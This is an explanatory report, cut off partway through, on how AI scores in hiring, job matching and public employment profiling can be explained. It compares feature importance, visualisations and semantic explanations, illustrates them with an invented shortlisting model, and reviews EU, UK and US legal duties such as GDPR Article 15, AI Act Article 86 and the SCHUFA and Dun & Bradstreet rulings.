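# Explaining AI recommendations in employment decisions: feature importance, visualisations and semantic explanations compared

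## Who acts on AI recommendations about employment, and what they need explained

Employers, recruitment agencies and public employment services use AI systems to score job applicants, match people with vacancies, predict which employees will leave, and estimate someone's chances of finding work. The output is normally a score, a rank or a category, and the organisation usually expects a person to act on it. This decision-maker may be a recruiter, a hiring manager or a job centre counsellor. The decision subject is the applicant, worker or job seeker whom the decision concerns. Explainable AI, the research field that tries to make model outputs understandable to people, offers both some account of where the output came from. In employment, this account usually consists of scores for each factor, a picture of the decision, or reasons in words.

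The best way to explain an AI recommendation depends on what the reader has to do next. A recruiter with several thousand applications to review and an applicant who has been rejected can need quite different explanations of the same score.

### Where models enter employment decisions

Employers use models early in hiring. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026. Its *Key findings* chapter describes tools that score and rank CVs, mark games and psychometric tests, score answers to interview questions, and in some cases predict personality from how a candidate talks on video. Employers mostly want these tools for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate schemes, where applicants have little experience to compare. One company in the ICO's examples gets around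 10,000 applications for 100 places.

Employers also filter applicants with what they call "kill questions", yes-or-no items such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. These need little explanation, because anyone who answers no can work out why they were rejected. Rejections based on scores are harder to work out. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) warns that an applicant whose score falls below a set threshold may be rejected before any recruiter sees the application. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes the vast majority of rejections to AI filtering.

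Job recommender systems rank vacancies for candidates, candidates for vacancies, or both. In *A challenge-based survey of e-recruitment recommendation systems*, Mashayekhi, Li and colleagues (2022) reviewed 123 papers on these systems and identified how recommending jobs differs from recommending products such as films or shoes. Unlike a film, a vacancy can take only one or a few people, so a recommendation is less useful to a candidate if stronger candidates have received it too. The employer also has to agree to the match, and someone may be able to do a job but not want it. A candidate who asks "Why this job?" can therefore mean "can I do it?", "would I like it?" or "would they take me?", and an explanation that doesn't separate these questions is not much use.

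Employers also use models to assess people they have already hired. *A Comprehensive Survey of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Talent Analytics* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that use performance appraisals to identify "high-potential" staff, and others that combine employee profiles, appraisals and reporting lines to predict promotion and departure. It is hard to say how many firms do this. The OECD surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. Its report, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, puts adoption of the evaluation tools at around 90% in the United States, 35% across four European countries and 11% in Japan, but this category includes target-setting and leaderboards, and not all of it is AI. Among managers who use such software, 27% reported trouble following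 its logic.

Public employment services use models for matching and for profiling (estimating how likely an unemployed person is to find work). The OECD's *A new dawn for public employment services* found that half of the services in its member countries used AI in some form in 2024. In Europe, 63% of services now report using AI for profiling or matching, according to European Commission figures cited in The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* (2026).

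The best-known profiling system is Austria's, although the country's employment service, the AMS, never ran it live and put it on hold in 2021 after privacy objections. *Better Together?* (2024) lists its inputs, which include gender, age group, citizenship, education, health and care duties, with care duties counting only for women. *Ethical Integration in Public Sector AI* (Bauer, Mühlbauer and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the weights: −0.14 for being a woman, −0.15 for care duties, −0.67 for health problems and −0.70 for being over 50. The model is a logistic regression, so the weights apply to the log-odds, and −0.67 roughly halves a person's odds of finding work. The system was designed to give the most support to people in the middle band. Sweden makes the same kind of forecast but gives extra help to those at highest risk of long-term unemployment. A job seeker with a low score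 would want to know which of these policies applies before looking at the weights.

### A small model to think with

An invented shortlisting model is easier to reason about than real systems, which have many inputs and often no readable weights. The invented model starts every applicant at 50 points, adds 20 for a required certificate and 10 for three years' experience, and adds another 10 if the applicant has both. It subtracts 15 for a career gap of over a year. The shortlist threshold is 80.

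One applicant has the certificate, the experience and a gap:

50 + 20 + 10 + 10 − 15 = 75

The applicant falls five points short, and the employer rejects the application. Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the whole model fits in a table.

| Applicant has | No long gap | Gap of over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither certificate nor experience | 50 | 35 |
| Experience only | 60 | 45 |
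| Certificate only | 70 | 55 |
| Certificate and experience | 90 | 75 |

Only one cell clears the threshold. The deduction for a gap looks modest, and it is smaller than the credit for the certificate, but nobody with a gap can reach the shortlist. Whoever set the weights may not have noticed this effect.

### Five roles and their questions

A recruiter decides which files to open and then which applicants go forward. For both decisions, it helps to know whether a file contains something that the model missed or misread. For the applicant on 75, the recruiter would want to learn that only the gap counted against them, and then check the CV to see what the gap was. The recruiter can do this only if the explanation points to information in the CV. Schellingerhout (2024), in *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems*, found that people got confused when an explanation cited work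 experience that was in the database but not in the CV they were reading.

The hiring manager has to pick someone and then work with them, so they need to know why they should choose one candidate over another and what is left to find out at interview. The shortlisting model's score gives no reason to prefer anyone on the list, because everyone who clears the threshold scores exactly 90, and a decent explanation would make this obvious.

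Managers also make many of the rejection decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, another chapter of the 2026 report, describes a manager who can see each candidate's answers along with a red, amber or green rating. The manager was trained to review every score, but in practice concentrates on the greens, may look at some ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO calls this rubber-stamping. An explanation of a red rating would not affect the manager's decision if the manager did not read it.

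A manager warned that an employee may leave needs to know what would make the person stay, which is a causal question. A long commute may predict departure, but the manager may have no way to shorten it, and some predictors may not be causes at all.

Counsellors in public employment services must choose what support to offer, often with the job seeker present. Much of what they learn in an interview never enters the model's data, so they have to judge whether the forecast holds for that person. The Austrian design let counsellors overrule the model's grouping but required them to give a reason, so they would have needed an explanation detailed enough to dispute. Lack of trust can also prevent a system from being adopted. Bauer and colleagues recount how Swiss caseworkers doubted the accuracy of a programme-selection tool and refused to use it, and it never got beyond pilots. However, a 2024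 study that they cite found an algorithm more accurate at forecasting re-employment than caseworkers or job seekers alone, so it is not clear that counsellors should overrule such forecasts freely.

Bauer and colleagues want explanations that the counsellor and the job seeker can discuss together, starting from a question like "Does this suggestion make sense to you?" If only the counsellor gets the explanation, the job seeker understands neither the counsellor's reasons nor the basis for the AI's recommendation.

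A rejected applicant can let the matter go, apply again with something changed, or challenge the result, and each choice requires different information. To challenge the result, they need to know what information about them decided the outcome and whether it is accurate. To reapply, they need to know what they could change, which excludes things like a past career gap. However, the ICO found that employers often gave candidates only general information about the tools, a reference to a supplier's privacy policy, or both.

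People affected by these systems also ask questions that explaining a single score would not answer. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people with little knowledge of AI half an hour to ask any questions about a system before voting on whether to adopt it. Twelve of them, mainly counsellors and job seekers, considered the Austrian profiling algorithm. Across both systems in the study, participants asked how the system would handle a particular case and what mistakes it was likely to make, but also what the intention behind it was, who was responsible for it and how someone could misuse it. Those who saw high risks asked more about intentions, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system worked. Five participants voted for the profiling algorithm and six against, with one vote missing.

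The auditor, who may work for the employer, an outside firm or a regulator, decides whether the system should keep running unchanged. One applicant's 75 is of little interest, because the auditor needs to know who the model treats worse, and through which inputs. For the shortlisting model, the auditor would start with the right-hand column of the table and then find out who has career gaps, which the model cannot show. If it is mostly people who have been ill or raised children, the model penalises illness and parenthood even though neither is an input. Bauer and colleagues plan to check combinations of features, such as women over 50 of a particular nationality, because separate checks on women and on older people can both miss bias against such a group. Only a few of the employers that talked to the ICO regularly reviewed their outcomes for bias.

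### Numbers, pictures and words

Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable person–job recommendations*, reviewed 85 studies and sorted explanation techniques by whether they act on the data, inside the model or on the output. This classification helps developers, but readers see the explanation as feature importance, a visualisation or a semantic explanation.

Feature importance gives each input a number or rank for how much it contributed to the output. For the applicant who scored 75, the certificate and the experience would get positive numbers and the gap a negative one. However, it is hard to decide how to divide the 10 points that the certificate and experience earn jointly.

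A decision visualisation is a picture of how the system reached its output. It could be a decision tree, a path through a graph, or a waterfall chart that rises from 50 to 90 and then falls to 75.

A semantic explanation gives reasons, usually in words, using job-related concepts such as skills, roles and requirements and the relations between them. An example is "The applicant meets both requirements for the post but has a career gap of over a year." Many systems that produce these explanations use a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are things such as people, skills and jobs, and whose edges are named relations between them.

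A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to change, for example that the applicant would have scored 90 and made the shortlist without the gap. It can appear in any of these formats.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation, such as the sum that ends in 75, accounts for one output, while a global explanation, such as the table, describes how the model works in general. The sum is correct and complete, but an applicant could read it without realising that nobody with a gap gets through, because it doesn't show that no other points were available.

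Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what determined the output, and plausibility is the degree to which it seems reasonable to its reader. "Other candidates had more experience" would be a plausible reason for the rejection but a false one, because the model gives no credit for experience beyond three years. The faithful reason is that the applicant met every requirement and lost out because of a gap. That sounds worse, which is a good argument for letting the employer see it.

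Readers may be poor at telling real explanations from random ones. Schellingerhout had 30 people (ten candidates, ten recruiters and ten company representatives) choose the best match from a list of recommendations twice, once with real explanations from the model and once with random ones. With the real explanations, participants gave slightly higher ratings for usefulness, trust and transparency, though the difference was not statistically significant, and they chose correctly less often. The groups were small and participants were role-playing with other people's CVs, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Schellingerhout's interpretation is that people applied their own reasoning and paid little attention to the explanations. Even so, a high rating from users is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

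Bauer and colleagues point out that an explanation can leave out gender even when gender weighs heavily in the prediction, making a biased model look neutral. Designers can cause this deliberately or by accident.

### Three benefits that come apart

Advocates claim that explanations improve understanding, oversight and contestability. Readers understand a model if they can say how it reached an output and predict what it would do with a different case. Oversight is a person's ability to notice a faulty output and override it. It depends on trust calibration, which is how closely people's reliance on a system matches how often it is right. Following the system's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. Contestability is the ability of the person a decision is about to challenge it and have it reconsidered on its merits.

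Even understanding is hard to measure. Participants in Schmude and colleagues' study became more confident in their decisions after getting answers, although they had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how much they had understood. Some tried to leave the understanding to someone else.

A recruiter can understand every rule in a shortlisting model without knowing whether people with career gaps do the job any worse. To catch a bad output, the recruiter needs information from outside the model, such as the reason for a candidate's gap or a record of how past hires turned out. The recruiter also needs the time to look and the authority to change the result. A recruiter who has hardly any understanding of the model, but knows that it tends to be wrong about people with gaps, can still provide decent oversight by rereading those candidates' files.

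Tang and colleagues list increased user trust among the outcomes they hope for from explanations, but more trust improves calibration only if people trusted the system too little to begin with. In hiring, it is hard to say how often a system is right because, as Schellingerhout notes, the "correct" matches are often recruiters' earlier judgements.

An applicant can successfully contest a decision while understanding very little. If the software misread a date and invented a gap, the applicant only needs to learn that the system recorded a gap and to reach somebody with the power to correct it. The correction brings the score to 90. An applicant whose gap is real may understand the whole table and still be unable to change the decision, because only the rule is left to dispute. A reviewer who rechecks the sum, gets 75 again and confirms the rejection has not reconsidered the case on its merits.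 Good oversight inside the firm does not solve this problem. A careful recruiter may rescue some applicants with gaps, but those whose files nobody opened will not hear about it and cannot ask for the same treatment.

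## What the law requires employers to explain

The law sets two separate duties. Decision-makers must get enough information to oversee the system, and people subject to a decision can ask for an explanation of it. An employer that explains every score to its recruiters can therefore still owe a rejected applicant an explanation. The EU's AI Act contains both duties, but the parts that matter for hiring have not yet taken effect. EU data-protection law mostly concerns the second duty, and applicants can use it now.

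### What the AI Act gives the decision-maker

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify as high-risk. In recruitment, according to the Austrian regulator RTR, these include targeted job advertisements and the screening or filtering of applications. The same entry covers systems for promotion, dismissal and performance monitoring. A profiling tool used to decide who gets help from a job centre fits better under a separate entry on essential public services.

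Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that a person can understand their limits, stay alert to the risk of relying on them too much, and disregard or override an output.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* sets out the duties of the deployer, which in hiring is usually the employer. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and tell applicants that such a system is involved in decisions about them. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which could help an applicant who wants to know what the software recorded.

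These articles require that oversight be possible, but it is less clear that they require much of it in practice. The manager in the ICO's example, who glanced at red ratings before rejecting people, had training and could have changed the result. Article 26 sets no minimum time for reviewing each file and leaves employers free to organise their own resources. Whether a better explanation would have changed the manager's habits is an empirical question.

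### What Article 86 gives the applicant, and when

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken".

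For the applicant who scored 75 in the invented shortlisting model, a decent answer would be that the software scored the application, that the employer rejected everyone below 80, and that a career gap kept the score below that threshold. An employer might try to tell the applicant less, because Article 86 doesn't expressly require it to explain how the model reached the score.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU's Official Journal published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the high-risk rules for employment to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late.

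The Omnibus postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26, but oddly it does not seem to postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* shows no amendment to the article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page still gives 2 August 2026 as its start date. On paper, rejected applicants therefore already have this right.

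Applicants probably can't use Article 86 yet, because Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. In slides for national delegations, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the European Commission argued that no system is high-risk until Article 6 applies, so Article 86 has no practical effect until then. The slides concerned the original proposal, but the final regulation postpones the same sections. An applicant could object that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that list already exists. That argument looks weak because the list gets its legal effect from Article 6, but a court would have to decide.

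Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that installs a screening tool in November 2027 could therefore have no duty to give applicants an explanation under Article 86 until the tool's design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a firm deadline of 2 August 2030, so job seekers assessed by a public authority's old profiling tool may eventually get an explanation when applicants assessed by a private firm's old tool would not.

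The Omnibus also weakened a duty to staff that already applied. Employers now have to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. However, the Omnibus lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect bias. This could help an auditor find out which groups have career gaps, but nobody is required to check.

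### When a score is already a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

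The word "solely" creates a difficulty. Employers could easily avoid these rules if having a manager approve every rejection meant that the process no longer counted as solely automated.

The EU's highest court, the CJEU (2023), limited this loophole on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. The German court hearing her case saw that she could be left without an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would not have to explain a decision it had not made and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

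The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

SCHUFA was about credit, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily to hiring, and the ruling cites the GDPR's example of e-recruiting without human intervention. Suppose an outside company supplies the score of 75 and the employer rejects practically everyone below 80. The score then looks like the decision, even if a recruiter issues the rejection. The boundary is uncertain, though. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. An employer whose recruiters overturn one automated rejection in five could reasonably argue that the score does not decide the outcome.

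The more carefully a recruiter reviews the system's output, the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act would help, since it also covers decisions that a person makes based on the output. According to a commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right. It applies only where other EU law gives no equivalent right, but it could still apply to many hiring decisions because employers usually keep a recruiter involved.

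### What counts as meaningful information

The CJEU explained what Article 15(1)(h) requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it supplied suggested that she was creditworthy.

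The CJEU ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which data the company had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. If the real profiling differed from the "equal weighting" account, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference.

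The court also suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, so it might be enough to tell the applicant who scored 75 that they would have passed without the career gap.

A different part of Article 15 lets people see the personal data an organisation holds about them, so they can check it. This right may be more useful when the software has recorded a gap by mistake.

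Companies can still invoke trade secrets, but they can't decide for themselves what to withhold. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that considers the information protected must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An employer therefore can't refuse an explanation just by saying that the vendor's model is confidential.

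These rights may change. The Commission has proposed a separate omnibus that would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights organisations, objects that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next.

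### Platform workers

Workers for ride-hailing, delivery and similar platforms have a more specific right under the Platform Work Directive of 2024. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, even when a human signs off on it. The platform must also name a contact person who can discuss the decision.

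If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. The directive does not give these rights to ordinary job applicants.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed its rules on automated decisions. Article 22 had generally prohibited organisations from making significant decisions automatically. The Act allows them to do so, provided they tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

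The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement. This creates a legal problem for an employer whose manager rubber-stamps recommendations, as in the ICO's example, because a glance at a red rating may not count as meaningful involvement. The two CJEU rulings came after Brexit and do not bind British courts, although judges may take them into account.

The ICO's guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI*, written with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, offers more detail than the statute. It distinguishes six types of explanation:

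- rationale, or the reasons for the decision;
- responsibility, or who was involved and whom to contact;
- data, or what information went into the decision and how;
- fairness, or the steps taken against bias;
- safety and performance, or how accurate and reliable the system is;
- impact, or how the system affects individuals and society.

These types differ in content, and an employer could present most of them as numbers, pictures or words. Only the first two or three would help an applicant understand a particular rejection. The rest relate more closely to the questions about mistakes and intentions that Schmude and colleagues heard from job seekers and counsellors.

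### The United States

American rules vary by state. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making, including in hiring, promotion and dismissal. Businesses already using such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. When a person asks, businesses must explain in plain language how the technology processed that person's information and how they used its output. They may leave out trade secrets, and this exemption is much easier to use than the one the CJEU allows.

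Human involvement takes a system outside these Californian rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This describes oversight fairly well, and it gives employers a reason to explain the system to their recruiters.

As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required employers to tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, the AI system's contribution to it, and the type and source of the data used. It also allowed applicants to correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025, before the Act had taken effect, the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. The original text shows how such a law might look, but it may not reflect what Colorado employers must do today.

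*Kistler v. Eightfold*, a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, is based on the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. Under the Act, an employer must give an applicant a copy of a "consumer report" before rejecting them because of it, and the applicant can dispute errors. The applicants who sued argue that Eightfold, which sells hiring software, produces such reports when it compiles information on applicants and scores them. Eightfold disputes this. If the argument succeeded, an applicant with a wrongly recorded career gap could find the mistake in time to correct it, but the Act would not necessarily entitle them to an explanation of how the gap affected their score.

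### Format and faithfulness

None of these rules requires an employer to use feature importance, a visualisation or a semantic explanation. They differ in how directly they require the explanation to describe the model accurately.

| Rule | Recipient | Required format | Faithfulness to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Decision-maker | None fixed | Implied, since the person must be able to interpret outputs correctly |
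| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision subject | "Clear and meaningful" | Not stated |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Decision subject | Concise and in plain language; a complex formula is not enough | Required, through the words "actually applied" |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Platform worker | Spoken or written; written reasons for serious decisions | Not stated |
| UK law after the 2025 Act | Decision subject | Plain language | Not stated in the new safeguards |
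| California's 2025 rules | Decision subject | Plain language | Implied, since the business must explain how it processed the person's data |
| Colorado's Act as passed in 2024 | Decision subject | Plain-language statement | Partly, through the "principal reasons" and the system's contribution |

The GDPR comes closest to specifying a format for explanations. Recital 58 recommends clear and plain language and, "where appropriate", visualisation. A recital guides interpretation and doesn't create a duty by itself, so employers can use a waterfall chart but don't have to.

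"Actually applied" is the strongest wording on faithfulness. Telling the applicant who scored 75 that other candidates had more experience would not meet this standard, but an applicant would struggle to prove that. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, an expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose the formula, the customer's value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule over the six months before and after hers. With that material, the customer could have checked whether the explanation matched the calculation. The CJEU did not make the formula part of the explanation, and it left disputes over protected material to authorities and courts.

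It also did not decide how accurate an explanation must be when nobody can read the procedure directly from the model. Many explanation tools only estimate which inputs mattered, and two tools can produce different estimates for the same applicant. An employer could report one of those estimates in good faith without knowing whether it describes the procedure actually applied.

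## The case for feature importance

An employer that has to explain how it treated an applicant's data can start by calculating feature importance, which is how much each input contributed to the model's output. These scores have a clear advantage over a written reason because they come from the model. A recruiter can write "other candidates had more experience" without opening the software, but calculating a score for experience requires running the model and measuring how experience affects the output.

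With the right method, the scores also add up to the output, so if someone leaves out an awkward input, the total no longer matches. An employer can calculate the scores the same way for every applicant and compare the results. An auditor can look for inputs that shouldn't count, such as gender.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) uses feature importance to examine a model that sorted online posts into ones about Christianity and ones about atheism. The model got 94% of unseen posts right, but it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. The accuracy figure alone could not have revealed this problem. A hiring model could rely on something equally irrelevant, such as a popular CV template.

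### How Shapley values divide a score

Credit is harder to divide when inputs interact. In the invented shortlisting model, the certificate and the experience together add 10 points that neither adds alone. Shapley values divide these points by averaging what each input adds across every order in which the inputs can be added. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values.

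The calculation compares the applicant being scored with a baseline, which can be another applicant or a group of applicants. It replaces the baseline's inputs with the applicant's, one at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the changes for each input.

Suppose the baseline is an applicant with no certificate, no experience and no gap, who scores 50. If the certificate comes before the experience, the certificate adds 20 and the experience then adds 20, because it brings the joint 10 points with it. If the experience comes first, it adds 10 and the certificate adds 30. Each happens in three of the six possible orders, so the certificate gets 25 and the experience 15. The gap always subtracts 15. For the applicant who scored 75, this gives:

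50 + 25 + 15 − 15 = 75

The general formula for the Shapley value of input i is:

φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that excludes i, and s is the size of that set. v(S) is the model's score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and all the others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the certificate, S can be empty, the experience alone, the gap alone, or both:

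20 × 1/3 + 30 × 1/6 + 20 × 1/6 + 30 × 1/3 = 25

Lundberg and Lee showed that, once the baseline is fixed, no other way of giving each input one number has all three of these properties:

- the numbers add up exactly to the output;
- a missing input gets zero;
- if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its number doesn't fall.

The number of sets doubles with each extra input. Three inputs need eight runs of the model and 20 need over a million, so SHAP usually estimates the values by sampling or uses shortcuts for particular types of model.

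Comparing applicants takes some care. Someone with only the certificate would get 20 points for it, while the applicant who scored 75 got 25. The model applied the same rule to both, but the second applicant's 25 points include half of the joint bonus.

### LIME and global importance

LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, fits a simple model around one case. It makes many altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the original model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Copies closer to the real applicant count for more. The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation.

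If LIME gave all eight kinds of applicant in the shortlisting model equal weight, it would assign 25 to the certificate and 15 to the experience, as SHAP does. The more weight it gives to close copies of the applicant, the nearer these numbers get to 30 and 20, because removing only the certificate lowers the applicant's score from 75 to 45, and removing only the experience lowers it to 55. LIME's numbers also needn't add up to the model's output. With equal weighting, the fitted sum is 72.5, not 75.

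Both methods explain a single output. To get global importance, analysts often average each input's absolute SHAP value over many cases. *Detecting Deceptive Recruitment* (2026) does this for a model that screens job advertisements for signs of labour exploitation, and uses the individual values to explain why a particular advertisement got its risk score.

The feature that matters most to one person can have a low global average. Suppose 10 out of 100 applicants have a long gap and half have the certificate. Against the baseline of 50, the gap's average importance is 1.5 points, while the certificate's is at least 10. The gap would rank far below the certificate globally, even though it is the only thing keeping some fully qualified applicants off the shortlist.

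### The choice of baseline

The scores for the applicant on 75 depend heavily on the baseline.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Certificate | Experience | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with none of the three | 50 | +25 | +15 | −15 | 75 |
| Applicant with certificate and experience, no gap | 90 | 0 | 0 | −15 | 75 |
| Average of one applicant of each kind | 60 | +13.75 | +8.75 | −7.5 | 75 |

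The certificate can be worth 25 points, 13.75 or nothing because importance is always a comparison, and each row uses a different one. The first row shows how the applicant got to 75 from nothing. The second shows why they scored less than someone who made the shortlist. The third shows how they differ from the average applicant.

All three rows are correct, but a rejected applicant needs the second. If they saw only the first, they might think that more experience would have helped, when the model gives no credit for it. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method relies on assumptions such as the choice of baseline, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting the baseline would help, although the employer would still choose it.

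Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, recommends that auditors testing for discrimination set a candidate's protected characteristics, and inputs closely tied to them, to the values of the advantaged group. The auditors then score the candidate again and check whether the decision changes.

Barach also found that the share of importance belonging to protected inputs is a poor guide to which decisions they changed. In the shortlisting model, an applicant with only a gap scores 35 against the baseline of 50. The gap accounts for all of the difference, but the applicant would still have missed the shortlist without it. For the applicant on 75, the gap accounts for only 15 of the 55 points of movement, but without it they would have been shortlisted.

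In Barach's test on US census records, which used high income as a proxy for a successful application, the share scored 0.265 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The change in score after resetting the protected inputs scored 0.963. The comparison slightly favours the second method, because Barach used the same resetting to define which decisions counted as biased. Still, a reviewer who read the 5% of decisions that the method ranked highest would have found 55% of the candidates it identified as harmed.

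How the data is grouped also affects the scores. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the same model and changed only how the explanation represented age. For one person in US census data, age fell from the most important input to the fifth when they replaced exact ages with ranges. This can happen because an exact age of 30 may be unusual in a dataset where being under 50 is normal. Merging some racial categories also reduced the importance of race to nearly zero. An auditor should therefore ask for scores based on the original values, along with a record of any grouping.

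### Correlated inputs and proxies

Shapley values become ambiguous when inputs are related. Suppose the shortlisting data includes gender, but the model ignores it. Every applicant has the certificate and the experience. Half are women, 40% of the women have a long gap, and none of the men do. The average score is 87, and a woman with a gap scores 75.

One version of the calculation treats gender and gaps as unrelated, so the gap gets −12 and gender gets zero. The other version uses the relationship between them. Knowing only that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected score from 87 to 84, so gender gets −1.5 and the gap gets −10.5. In both versions, the contributions lower the score from 87 to 75.

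The first version describes the model's arithmetic better, but it has to score men with gaps, and this pool has none. The second shows that women lose more points, but it gives a score to an input the model never used. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP the second way and offered the first as an easier approximation. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the inputs are independent.

An explanation can wrongly attribute a prediction to a protected trait. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again from their age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses, so the explanation "because they are black" could match the model's predictions fairly well but misdescribe how it made them.

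The opposite mistake, overlooking real bias, is probably more dangerous in hiring, because an auditor who sees a score of zero for gender may stop looking too soon. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) recounts how Amazon's abandoned CV-screening tool learned from ten years of mostly male hiring to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". The paper describes after-the-fact explanations as a particularly unreliable way to audit hiring tools.

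Feature importance can still show an auditor which inputs to investigate, but the auditor may miss some bias even with data on which people have those inputs. When Barach corrected the decisions that protected inputs had changed, the gap in selection rates narrowed but didn't close, because inputs that Barach had classed as merit also partly reflected the protected traits.

### Disagreement between methods

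Data scientists often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation tools at work, and 21 had run into this problem. The interviewees cared most about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

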